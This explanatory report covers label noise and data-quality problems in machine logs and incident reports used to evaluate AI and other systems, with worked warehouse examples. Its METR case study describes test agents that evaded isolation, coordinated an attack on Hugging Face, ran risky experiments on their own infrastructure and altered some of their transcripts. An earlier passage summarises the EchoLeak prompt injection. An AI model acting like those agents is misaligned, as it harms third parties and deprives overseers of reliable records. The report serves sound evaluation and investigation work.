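# Data quality and label noise in logs used to evaluate the behaviour of AI systems

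## Machine logs, incident reports and the labels made from them

People who evaluate the safety of an AI system mostly want to know how often it fails and in what conditions. To find out, they count failures in records of its use, such as records of the miles a driver-assistance system has covered, the hours a computing service has run or the tasks an AI agent has attempted. Some of these records are *machine logs*, which a system writes automatically as it runs, with a time for each entry. The others are *incident reports*, which people write, mostly in free text, about something that went wrong. Both kinds can omit or incorrectly describe an *event*, meaning something that happened in the world.

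Logs are huge and mostly uneventful. Incident reports are few and arrive late, but each describes an event that someone has already judged to be a failure. Analysts therefore read a report, look for the stretch of log that covers the same event, and mark it as a failure with a *label*. *Label noise* is the difference between the labels in a dataset and what happened, and it affects every failure rate, system comparison and detector score computed from the dataset.

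### What each record holds

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco a moment after another car had struck her and thrown her into its path. The driverless car's data is detailed enough for *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) to time parts of the sequence to the hundredth of a second. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it touched her. At 1.83 seconds it moved off again to pull over, with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet before coming to rest at 8.8 seconds.

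The car's data gave times that no witness could have supplied, but its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) links that mistake to the car's attempt to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The data therefore contained raw evidence of the dragging but did not identify it as an event.

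Cruise also had to file written reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Its one-day and ten-day reports left out the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, and an update the following month included it. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company. An analyst working from the early reports alone would have labelled a collision and missed the dragging. No log records what a person notices, and accounts differ on what Cruise's remote staff saw that night. Koopman concludes from their statements that they seemed to know of the dragging almost at once, while a May article in Fortune (2024) says the internal investigation never resolved the question.

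Computer logs tend to show that something failed but not why. On 18 November 2025 the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, broke down for several hours. The monitoring firm ThousandEyes (2025) recorded HTTP 500 responses, which indicate that a server failed while processing a request, but people had to work out the cause. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the breakdown to a change of permissions in a database system. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Prince, the company's chief executive, was on the call during the outage and wrote the first version of the report afterwards. Finding the faulty files took two and a half hours. Before that, according to CircleID's *Configuration Chaos*, the company had mistaken the outage for a denial-of-service attack, a deliberate flood of traffic, so a report filed in the first hour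 might well have given an attack as the cause.

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task independently, over several steps. The log of one run is a *transcript*, which contains the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also includes the model's written reasoning and metadata such as timestamps. Public reports contain far less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw, since fixed, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away private data without any action by the user. Outsiders cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or distinguished them and complied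 anyway. An investigator would need the transcript to find out. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies, so the transcript of an incident reported after 30 days may no longer exist.

### An invented fleet of robots

Suppose a warehouse runs 200 robots, eight hours a day, for 90 days. Each robot writes ten records a second, each containing its position, wheel speed and motor current. That makes 288,000 records per robot per day and about 5.2 billion for the fleet over the 90 days. In the same period, staff file 40 collision reports, or one for about every 130 million records.

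One of the reports reads: "Dolly clipped a rack by dock 4, after lunch." The name Dolly doesn't appear in the log, which lists a robot with the serial number R-117 and has no record marked as a collision. The log probably shows a jump in motor current that afternoon, and probably several more from when R-117 braked hard to avoid someone's foot.

### Why the two records do not fit

Timing is the most obvious problem in these records, and it affects accounts of the Cloudflare outage even though everyone was trying to be exact. Prince puts the start at 11:20 and states that all his times are in UTC, the world's standard reference time. ThousandEyes gives "approximately 11:30 (UTC)". The first public status notice went out at 11:48, according to the copy that CAKE (2025), a software company, posted on its support site. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that Cloudflare switched one service back on in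 London around 8:13 a.m., but gave no time zone. In New York's winter time, five hours behind UTC, that is 13:13 UTC, which is also when CAKE's copy of the notices has another service recovering, so winter time is very likely right. However, the timestamp at the top of the article is in EDT, New York's summer time, which had ended on 2 November. Anyone who applies that time zone to the 8:13 figure places the event an hour early, an error equal to 36,000 records per machine in the robot fleet.

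Sources can still disagree after their times are converted correctly. SiliconANGLE reports that the disruption ended at 11:44 a.m. (16:44 UTC), while The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the outage was resolved at 17:06 UTC. Both may be right, since the end of an outage can mean when most traffic flows again or when all the engineers are satisfied that it is fixed.

Some reports come very late. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps speed under the driver's supervision, based on eleven collisions at scenes where emergency crews were working. It later added six more, including a 2020 collision in El Paso that happened before the investigation began but was missing from the original count.

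Nicknames cause problems too. A January 2024 article in Fortune mentions that people called the Cruise car "Panini", but such names aren't needed in a log. They can also be reused. If the warehouse staff retire Dolly and give its name to the replacement, the same name will refer to two serial numbers.

Some events appear in one set of records but not in another. For the most part, Tesla receives crash data from its cars by radio link only when an airbag or a similar explosive device has fired. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that airbags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes. The agency also found crashes with Autopilot engaged for which Tesla had received no such data. Since June 1996, administrators at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States have had to write up every supercomputer failure they deal with. Their records give the start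 and end of the failure, the machine affected, its workload and the root cause. USENIX's *The LANL data* explains that the records cover only failures that required an administrator. If a machine restarts by itself and carries on, the failure appears in the machine's log but not in the administrators' records.

A log can also contain an alarm when nothing has failed. According to Argonne National Laboratory, another American supercomputing centre, administrators sometimes generate "fatal" messages on purpose to complete maintenance checks. Oliner and Stearley (2007) examined the logs of five supercomputers and found that most logs lacked what they called "operational context", which would include whether a technician was working on the machine.

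### Units, labels and the two-by-two table

A *unit* is whatever carries one label, such as a log line, a time window, a run, a vehicle or a mile. A *label* records whether a unit contains a given kind of event. Analysts check labels by comparing them with *reference labels*, which they or others have made with more care. For instance, in *Alert Detection in System Logs*, Oliner, Aiken and Stearley scored an automatic detector against alerts that people had tagged by hand in the logs of four supercomputers. Reference labels can also be wrong, since people made them.

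The unit in the warehouse example is one robot on one day, which gives 200 × 90 = 18,000 robot-days. These are the *exposure*, the amount of operation in which an event could have happened, which in other settings may be counted in miles, hours or runs. Exposure is the denominator of any failure rate. Suppose that collisions took place on 60 robot-days, a fact nobody in a real warehouse could know. The staff reported 40 of them and left 20 unreported. The analysts matched 30 of the reports to the right robot-day and assigned the other ten to the wrong robot or the wrong day, where no collision had happened.

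| | Labelled as a collision | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision happened | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No collision | 10 | 17,930 | 17,940 |
| Total | 40 | 17,960 | 18,000 |

Each misplaced report creates one false label and leaves one collision unlabelled, so 30 collisions have no label although staff failed to report only 20.

Four numbers describe the table. *Prevalence* is the true share of units that contain an event, here 60 of 18,000, or 0.33 percent. *Sensitivity* is the share of units with a real event that carry the label: 30 of 60, or 50 percent. *Specificity* is the share of units without an event that the dataset correctly shows as having none: 17,930 of 17,940, or 99.94 percent. *Precision* is the share of labelled units that really contain an event, 30 of 40, or 75 percent. Precision follows from the other three:

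precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When collisions are rare, a small drop in specificity is enough for false collision labels to outnumber true ones. If specificity falls from 99.94 to 99 percent, about 179 robot-days carry a false collision label, and precision falls from 75 to 14 percent. Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is close to useless here because a dataset with no collision labels would score 99.7 percent.

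In practice, analysts see only the bottom row of the table, the 40 and the 17,960, and must estimate the rows above it from reference labels on a sample. *Differential error*, label error that is more frequent in one group than another, can also distort comparisons between groups. For example, if the night shift reports a smaller share of its collisions than the day shift does, its robots look safer than they are.

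### The four parts of a label

A label stored as a single bit combines several claims. "R-117 had a collision on day 41" covers what happened, to which unit, when, and according to whom. Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right.

Supercomputer users often report a failure in words like "my job failed", which don't identify whether the fault lies in the hardware, the file system, the network or somewhere else (Leak, Greiner and colleagues, 2018, *Supporting failure analysis with discoverable, annotated log datasets*). A score of "fail" for an AI agent is just as coarse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it covers both a coding agent that made a minor syntax error and one that deleted a whole branch of a code repository.

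Labels also depend on definitions, which can change. Dubois and colleagues wanted to label transcripts in which an agent had refused its task. Their first *scanner*, an automated method for labelling transcripts, searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". It missed refusals worded differently, so they switched to a scanner built on a language model. They then noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, and widened their definition of refusal to include these cases, which could change the labels on some of the same transcripts. Tesla's crash figures also depend on a definition. According to Senator Markey's office, the company counts a crash as involving its FSD driving system only if FSD was active at impact or within the five seconds before.

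The name "Dolly" may refer to unit R-117 or to the robot that took over the name. Choosing the wrong one produces the double error in the table.

The time in an incident report can be vague or wrong. A shift leader may write "after lunch", file the report a day later and put that day's date on it. An error of an hour within the afternoon doesn't affect a label that covers a robot's whole day, but it would put a label for a ten-second window on the wrong window.

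The "side collision" label in the Cruise data came from the car's own software. Before August 2023, NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 131 as indeterminate and another 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or Autopilot was not fully engaged. If the allegations had been copied directly as labels, more than a fifth would have been wrong or unsupported. The evidence for the remaining crashes also varied. For 510 of the crashes, the agency relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, with video and logs for some of them, and where these were unavailable it attached a confidence level to its own assessment. Most datasets would benefit from a similar note next to each label, recording who made the claim and what evidence they had.

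Errors at each step in building such a dataset carry over into the next, so the order of the work matters. Analysts check the machine logs before they label anything, because if a robot's clock is an hour fast, its incident reports will be matched to the wrong part of the log. Next they turn the free text of each report into a dated event, match it to the log, and decide how long a stretch of the log to label. Only then can they measure how often the labels are wrong, work out how those errors affect a rate or a comparison, and correct the result as far as the measurements allow. Missing data needs separate checks, because if a robot stops writing records when it hits a rack, there are no records of the collision to relabel.

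## Checking the machine logs before labelling

Before repairing anything, analysts set aside a copy of the machine logs that nobody will edit, because some repairs do more damage than the original fault. They write each repair into a new field next to the original, so that a colleague who doubts a corrected time, for example, can see the recorded one and restore it.

Process mining is a branch of data science that uses the logs of an organisation's computer systems to reconstruct how the organisation works. In *Event Log Imperfection Patterns*, Suriadi, Andrews and colleagues (2017) describe eleven faults in such logs that they and others had met repeatedly. For each fault they give a way to detect it, a remedy and the remedy's possible side effects. They use "case" to mean one pass through a process, such as one patient's visit to hospital, and "label" to mean the name of an activity in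 the log. Eight of the eleven faults carry over easily to the logs of robots and AI agents.

| Pattern | What it looks like in the log of a robot or an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Form-based Event Capture | Several actions share one time because the system saved them together |
| Inadvertent Time Travel | Events appear in an impossible order because a time is wrong |
| Unanchored Event | A program misreads times because it expects another format, such as month before day |
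| Elusive Case | Records carry no identifier for the run or robot that produced them |
| Scattered Case | The records of one run lie in several systems |
| Collateral Events | One event produces many records |
| Synonymous Labels | One kind of event has two names |
| Homonymous Label | Two kinds of event share a name |

The safe way to repair a fault in a log depends on its cause. Andrews, Emamjome and colleagues (2022), in *Root-cause Analysis of Process-data Quality Problems*, complain that analysts mostly treat the symptoms until their software accepts the log. They cite a review of 152 process-mining case studies, only a small minority of which investigated the causes of the faults.

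### Clocks and time zones

A drifting clock runs slightly fast or slow, so its error grows. To measure the drift, analysts need events that a second clock also recorded. In the warehouse, these might be the times when robot R-117 passes a dock door that has its own sensor. Plotting the robot's time minus the door's time for each passage, by date, usually shows what is wrong. Steady drift gives a sloping line. A wrong time zone gives a flat line, usually offset from zero by a whole number of hours, and a clock that someone has reset gives a step.

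Suppose R-117's clock was 12 seconds fast on day 0 and 192 seconds fast on day 90. At a steady rate, it gained two seconds a day, so on day 41 it was 12 + 2 × 41 = 94 seconds fast, which is 940 records. Subtracting 94 seconds from that day's times is safe if the clock errors measured at door passages between day 0 and day 90 lie close to a straight line. If the errors jump suddenly, the periods before and after the jump need separate lines.

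Time zones cause trouble because many logs leave them out. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the original version of syslog is still the dominant logging format in most computer environments, and its timestamps have no year, time zone or UTC offset. Windows logs store UTC internally, but exporting or displaying them can introduce errors. Local time also repeats an hour each autumn where clocks go back, so two records an hour apart can both read 01:30. Converting to UTC is safe only if the analyst knows which offset the machine was using on that date. *Event Time*, from the security company Secureworks, advises customers to have machines write the offset with every timestamp or log in UTC.

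Human error causes other time faults. Andrews and colleagues describe the "midnight problem", in which someone logs one event just before midnight and another just after, enters both clock times correctly, but forgets to change the date. The later event then appears almost a day before the earlier one. They also mention a data extraction mistake in which the format code for the month replaces the one for minutes. Every record from September would then show nine minutes past the hour, which is easy to spot in a count of records by minute. Extracting the data again fixes this, since the source system still has the original minutes.

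Fischer, Goel and colleagues warn in *Enhancing Event Log Quality* that wrong timestamps can put events in the wrong order. The method in *Detection and interactive repair of event ordering imperfection in process logs* finds suspect sequences with timestamp-based indicators, then repairs them using knowledge of the process. For example, a warehouse manager knows that a robot cannot unload a pallet before picking it up. The manager can use this to correct the order of the two records, but not to recover the exact time of either.

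When a machine's time is doubtful, it is safer to keep both that time and the time at which a server received the record than to replace one with the other, because a sudden change in the difference between them reveals either a clock fault or a delay in sending. Airship, whose software runs inside mobile apps, had this choice with phones. Phones send events in batches, sometimes long afterwards, because they save battery, lose their connection or wait until someone opens the app again. Airship's engineers believed that most of the events that looked old had happened nearer to the phone's time than to the server's, although the company's *Devices and timestamps seriously though wtf* says they had no hard evidence for this when they started to investigate.

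Some logs do not record the time of each action, so there are no timestamps to correct. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board with over 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between.

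The investigators reconstructed the times of the agents' actions. They looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and assumed that the actions between two such points were evenly spaced in time. To test this method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 of these tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. METR points out that the test favours the method, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually had others close by. The worst error was about nine hours, and estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be hours out. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for the ten that lay between known times were right to within a few minutes.

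METR mostly uses the times to chart messages per hour, which errors of this size hardly affect. But they would make labels for ten-second windows unreliable, since more than half of the test estimates were off by more than ten seconds. They can also put events in the wrong order. METR's classifier placed one event before the message board was created, and the investigators suspect a misordered transcript, a badly wrong time or a classifier mistake.

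### Duplicates

A robot that loses its radio link may send the same batch of records twice because it never received confirmation of the first delivery. R-117 can write at most 288,000 records in an eight-hour day, so a day with 300,000 must contain duplicates or records from another robot. If each record has a sequence number, it is safe to delete a second record with the same robot, number and contents.

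In logs without sequence numbers, identical records may be genuine measurements rather than duplicates. A parked robot records the same position, speed and current ten times a second. If an export rounds the times to whole seconds, those ten records become identical, and a program that removes duplicates will delete nine of them.

Combining overlapping exports also creates duplicates. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts and later a second set of 1,196. The counts add up to about 1,481, but because the sets overlapped, they contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

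Collateral Events are several correct records of one incident. When R-117 hits a rack, for example, the log may show a jump in current, an emergency stop and a restart, which a program that counts alarms will treat as three failures. Analysts should group these records under one event and keep them all. Some systems also record things that never happened. Andrews and colleagues describe forms that log every field whenever a user saves a change to one of them, so the log appears to show activity in all the others.

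METR's copy of the message board had 1,200,597 rows that the agents had marked as messages, about 17 times the number of messages and files, because the agents had cut files into pieces to send them. Of these rows, 1,048,169 came from 5,855 files. To estimate how many whole files the agents sent, the investigators weighted each row by one divided by the number of pieces in its file. They also built a second list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, more than the agents had posted. Some of the excess was double counting, which METR expects happened 2 to 10 percent of the time, but it thinks a larger part came from messages that agents tried to post and could not, for example because they were too long. Removing duplicates would not eliminate these failed messages, since each appears only once, so analysts would have to check each attempt against the board.

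### Gaps and truncated runs

The same arithmetic shows when records are missing. If R-117 has 259,200 records for a day instead of 288,000, it is 48 minutes short. The missing time could be many short losses of radio contact, spread evenly over the day, or one long gap that began with a jump in motor current, which would be a reason to inspect the robot. Analysts therefore list every gap with its start, its length and the last few records before it.

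Gaps in a log are rarely safe to fill with estimates. Estimating a robot's position during a two-second gap does no harm, because the position must lie close to those on either side. But a collision appears as a momentary jump in motor current, and an estimate drawn between two normal values will never contain that jump. It is safer to mark the 48 minutes as unobserved and leave them out of the exposure as well, or the robot will seem to have worked through them without a collision.

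A truncated run is harder to notice, since nothing follows the missing part. If a log normally ends with a closing record, any run without one stopped early or lost its end. Otherwise, analysts need an independent record of the same activity, such as the message board METR had. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, they found the agent but not the action, mostly because the message was written after the transcript ended or during a stretch of lost activity. They could not identify who wrote the remaining message.

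Three of those messages appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the transcripts of their likely authors stopped. Either the transcripts were incomplete or something the agents had started was still running without them. METR considers the second explanation possible for the last of the three messages. Activity also disappeared when the system reset an agent's container, the isolated software environment it worked in. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending messages that were under its own name. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they had found the board, and that its transcripts contain a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board in the week of the attack.

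When many runs stop at the same moment, the cause probably lies outside any single run. In two batches of agents that had started at different times, a large share stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

Analysts can also introduce gaps in the data when they process it. METR used AI agents for much of its processing, and the investigators did not realise for some time that one agent had missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure. Counting the records before and after every processing step is an easy way to guard against this.

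### Reused and changed identifiers

In the warehouse example, the nickname Dolly passed from one robot to another. Serial numbers can be unreliable too. If a technician replaces R-117's control board, its log may stop under one number and continue under another, as if one robot had left the fleet and a new one had joined. If the technician fits the old board to a different robot, one log will combine the histories of two robots. Signs of a reused identifier include physically impossible events, such as a robot appearing at both ends of the building within a second, and sudden changes in behaviour. When an identifier changes, one log ends just before another begins.

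When an identifier starts referring to a different machine, analysts keep a table of which machine each identifier referred to and between which dates. The technicians' work orders are the best source for this table. A global search and replace is the wrong repair because it also alters the records from before the change.

Records can also lack an identifier or carry the wrong one. *Object-centric event-data imperfection patterns* (Sadeghianasl, Wynn and colleagues, 2026) extends the catalogue to logs in which one event may concern several things. One example is a hospital log compiled from four datasets: ambulance journeys, emergency visits, intensive care and laboratory tests. Some of the datasets have no patient identifier in common. Staff order tests for a patient in intensive care, but the tests carry the number of the earlier emergency visit. Anyone studying intensive care then sees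 a long, unexplained wait between the patient's arrival and the first consultation with a specialist, although staff were running tests throughout.

Linking such records by time is safe when only one candidate fits. If two patients were in intensive care that afternoon, the record should stay unlinked, because a wrong guess would attach it to the other patient, where nobody would look for the error.

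The OpenAI agents chose their own names, and many based them on their tasks. The agent that set up the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived and also took a name beginning with PHASEONE. METR's investigators first took PHASEONE to be a phase in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was a name, usually referring to the later agent. That agent was assigning work to hundreds of others, so by misreading the name the investigators had missed the main coordinator. A table matching names to transcripts would have exposed the error, but they did not have most of the transcripts until the third visit.

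### Fields that change meaning

Software updates often change what a field records without changing its name. Suppose the robots' software sets a field called "hard stop" when motor current exceeds 12 amps. An update lowers the limit to 8 amps, and hard stops per robot rise fourfold overnight. On a monthly chart, the fleet would appear to have become dangerous. Plotting the field by software version avoids this mistake, particularly if some robots received the update a week later than others. A jump caused by the update appears when each robot is updated, while a real change in the warehouse, such as a wet floor, affects every robot on the same day.

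If the log still contains the motor current, analysts can apply one limit to the whole period and ignore the old field. If it contains only the field, they have to treat the periods before and after the update as separate datasets. A change of units is easier to handle, because analysts can divide milliamps by 1,000 to get amps, as long as the release notes or an overlap between versions confirm the change. Secureworks asks customers to report changes to a manufacturer's log format, with samples, so that it can update the programs that read the log.

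Organisations change the meaning of fields too. Andrews and colleagues examine Australian public hospitals, which stood to gain money if an agreed share of emergency patients left the emergency department within four hours. Many hospitals opened short-stay units next to their emergency departments. Hospital systems recorded patients who moved into one as having left the department, though they might still be under observation a few metres away. The field for time spent in the emergency department kept its name but no longer measured the same thing, and no conversion factor exists for the change. Data from before and after the units opened need separate analysis, unless analysts can use the hospital's records to add the short-stay hours back in.

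### Missing values stored as zero

Some systems record a zero when a reading is missing. If R-117 draws an average of 4 amps over eight hours but its current sensor fails for two of them and the log fills up with zeros, the logged average falls to 3 amps. Worse, a collision during those two hours leaves no jump in the logged current. A moving robot's motor draws some current, so zero current alongside a positive wheel speed means that the sensor had failed. Long runs of exactly zero are suspicious in any field that normally varies. A missing time stored as zero is easier to recognise, because many computers count time from the start of 1970 and the record will carry the date 1 January 1970.

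Fields with only two values are riskier. A zero under "collision" can mean that the software checked for a collision and found none, or that it was not checking. An agent's score can be ambiguous in the same way, because some evaluation software may store a zero if a run crashes before scoring, and zero is also the score for failing the task. Dubois and colleagues advise people to check transcripts for problems such as missing tools, connection timeouts and faulty settings in the agent's environment, any of which can cause a failure that has little to do with the agent.

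In vehicle data, missing mileage stored as zero understates the distance driven and inflates the crash rate. Analysts should replace a zero with an explicit "missing" mark only where another field shows that no measurement took place. Marking all zeros as missing would delete the true ones, such as the current of a switched-off robot. Filling in the average is no better here, since it makes a broken sensor's readings look normal.

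### Dropping the runs that did not finish

Analysts must then decide what to do with the damaged runs, and many remove the incomplete ones. Dubois and colleagues, whose guide to log analysis comes from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and several other bodies, present this as a normal part of preparing the data. In their example, they removed empty and incomplete runs, checked that every combination of model and test had the same number of samples, and put the descriptive fields and scores into one format. That left 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 hacking challenges. They also recommend removing sensitive or personal information and adding useful context, such as written solutions to the tasks. But they say the choice between excluding incomplete runs, filling in missing values and carrying on with incomplete data depends on the goals of the analysis.

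Leaving out unfinished runs can change the answer to a safety question. In a hypothetical set of 400 runs of an AI agent, an incident means that the agent deleted files it had no permission to touch. Of the 360 runs that finished, 18 contained an incident. Somebody who closely read the 40 unfinished runs found an incident in 12. The incident rate is 5% without the unfinished runs and 7.5% with them.

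| | Runs | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 360 | 18 | 5% |
| Did not finish | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |

Dropping the 40 gives an incident rate of 5 percent when the true share is 7.5 percent. The analysts have removed a tenth of the runs and two-fifths of the incidents. The size of the error follows from two quantities:

error = share of runs that did not finish × (incident share in unfinished runs − incident share in finished runs)

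Dropping the 40 incomplete runs lowers the agent's measured incident rate by 0.10 × (30 − 5) = 2.5 percentage points, from 7.5 to 5 percent. The error is zero if complete and incomplete runs have the same incident rate, and small if very few runs are incomplete. It can also distort comparisons between agents. If a second agent finishes all of its 400 runs and has incidents in 24, its rate is 6 percent. It is safer than the first agent, but it looks worse once the analysts drop the first agent's incomplete runs.

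Unfinished runs are likely to contain more incidents than finished ones. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files may delete something it needs to continue. On the evening of 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, some of the OpenAI agents ran risky experiments on the systems that kept them running. METR found that seven agents stopped within one five-minute interval, while no more than four stopped in any other such interval in the surrounding 16 hours. METR suspects that these agents crashed their own runs but did not have time to confirm it.

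Dropping unfinished runs is defensible when something unrelated to the agent's behaviour ended them and an outside record, such as a power company's notice of a cut, confirms it. Analysts should still check that the lost runs resemble the others, because a power cut is more likely to hit a long run, and a long run has had more time for an incident. Removing a run that never started is harmless, because no incident could have happened in it. It is also reasonable to drop unfinished runs if the question concerns only finished ones, such as how often completed work contains a hidden error, as long as the analysts state this with the published figure.

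If the analysts repeat each of the 40 failed runs until it finishes, they will have 400 complete runs and pass the check for equal numbers of samples, but the sample will be biased towards attempts in which nothing went badly wrong. They should keep the original attempts and count them.

If the 40 transcripts are unreadable, analysts can still give lower and upper limits for the share of transcripts that contain an incident. The share is 4.5 percent (18 of 400) if none of the 40 contained an incident, and 14.5 percent (58 of 400) if all of them did. The range is wide because a tenth of the data is missing, which a reader could not tell from "5 percent" alone.

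### Runs that never reached the analysts

An analyst cannot tell from a dataset alone how many runs are missing from it. Andrews and colleagues work through a hypothetical hospital log that contains fewer patients than the hospital treated. They consider whether staff failed to record some patients, the computer system blocked or archived some records, people disagreed about what counts as a case, or the person who extracted the log left some out. In their example, privacy rules stopped that person from releasing the records of certain groups. An analyst who knows this can ask for permission or limit the conclusions to the remaining patients.

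METR's dataset grew over three visits to OpenAI. On the first, at the end of July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and some 150,000 rows from the message board, and by the end they had about 200 more transcripts and the full set of rows. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the attack. On the second visit, in early August, the investigators tested how complete the set was by trying to trace a random sample of messages to their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search.

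Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, because three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of about 4 to 48 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, around 300 of which were clearly about the attack. It traced 25 percent of them and inferred that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. By then METR had written two drafts of its report and had warned readers in both that the data might be incomplete.

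For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the test that mentioned the board's address in its message format. This produced the 1,196 transcripts. The 100-message test then traced all but one message to an agent in the enlarged set. METR concludes that those agents wrote well over 95 percent of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 94.6 percent and because AI agents did the tracing.

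The test also misses any agent that never used the board, because it samples only the board's messages. Some agents exchanged information in other places, including outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95 percent of the forbidden messages that agents sent through the same software, a figure that METR finds plausible but did not check carefully. METR estimates that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, so investigators need a second copy of the logs where the system under test cannot reach it.

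## Turning written incident reports into dated events

Once the machine logs are in order, analysts turn to the incident reports. Most are a few sentences of free text, and a program cannot search a log using a vague time such as "after lunch". Analysts therefore rewrite each report as one or more table rows, each giving a single event's type, the machine involved, the time with its uncertainty, and the severity.

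It is best to finish the rows before looking at the log for those days. An analyst who has seen a jump in R-117's motor current at 13:52 will be tempted to read "after lunch" as 13:52, and the report and the log will then seem to agree more closely than they do.

### One report, step by step

Suppose the shift leader submitted a slightly longer report about Dolly at 08:40 on Tuesday 12 May: "Yesterday after lunch Dolly clipped a rack by dock 4, about ten minutes before the pallet delivery. One box fell, nobody hurt. She did the same thing on Friday."

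The text contains four time expressions: "yesterday", "after lunch", "about ten minutes before the pallet delivery" and "on Friday". All four describe when something happened, while 08:40 on 12 May is when the shift leader sent the form. Programs often treat the submission time as the event time, because the form stores it in a separate field. Analysts still need the submission time to date "yesterday" and "Friday". Counting back from Tuesday 12 May gives Monday 11 May, day 41 of the 90, for "yesterday" and 8 May for "Friday". But if the shift leader typed the text on Monday evening and sent it the next morning, "yesterday" was Sunday.

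The lunch break ended at 12:30 and the shift at 16:00, so "after lunch" covers three and a half hours, or 126,000 of R-117's records. The dock's log puts the delivery at 13:50, and ten minutes earlier is 13:40. People round such figures, so "about ten minutes" could reasonably mean anything from five to twenty. That gives an interval from 13:30 to 13:45, or 9,000 records. The analyst stores the earliest time, the latest time and the best guess, all with their UTC offset, and also keeps the wider interval in case the shift leader meant a different delivery.

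The next step is to match names to robots. The technicians' work orders show that R-117 took over the name Dolly from R-086 on Saturday 9 May, so Dolly on Monday was R-117. Friday's robot is unclear, because "she" could mean the robot called Dolly on Friday or the one called Dolly now. The shift leader can quickly settle this. If nobody can ask them, the row should list both robots.

A report about an AI product may name the brand but not the version, the settings or the company that deployed it. Many incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, concern the same few models. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls matching incidents by tool or vendor name the least reliable approach, partly because a popular model accumulates incidents from unrelated applications.

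The analyst then picks an event type from the warehouse's list and rates the severity. The analyst also records the facts behind the rating in the row, so that someone using a different scale can rate the event again.

| Field | Monday's event | Friday's event |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Collision with a fixed object ("clipped a rack") | Collision with a fixed object ("the same thing") |
| Machine | R-117 ("Dolly") | R-086 or R-117 ("She") |
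| Time | 11 May, 13:30 to 13:45 ("about ten minutes before the pallet delivery") | 8 May, 08:00 to 16:00 ("on Friday") |
| Severity | Minor ("One box fell, nobody hurt") | Not stated |

Friday's severity stays empty because the shift leader mentioned the box only for Monday. A program that must fill every field would probably copy "minor" from Monday, adding a fact that nobody reported.

The quoted words let a colleague check each field without reading the whole report. They are especially useful when a language model has filled in the table, because a short program can confirm that every quoted phrase occurs in the report. This check catches invented details but misses misreadings, such as when the model quotes "Dolly" correctly but attaches it to the wrong serial number.

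### When reports and events do not pair up

On the same Tuesday, a technician files another report: "Rack upright at dock 4 bent, found this morning." "This morning" is when the technician noticed the damage, which could have happened at any time since the last inspection. If that inspection was on Saturday evening, Monday's collision could have caused the damage but Friday's could not. The analyst links the report to Monday's event and notes that an unreported collision on Sunday would explain the damage just as well.

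These two reports describe two events: both cover Monday's, and one also covers Friday's. If each of the other 38 reports in the warehouse describes one separate event, the 40 reports describe 40 events. A program that makes one row per report would also produce 40 rows, so its total would be correct even though it had counted Monday's event twice and missed Friday's.

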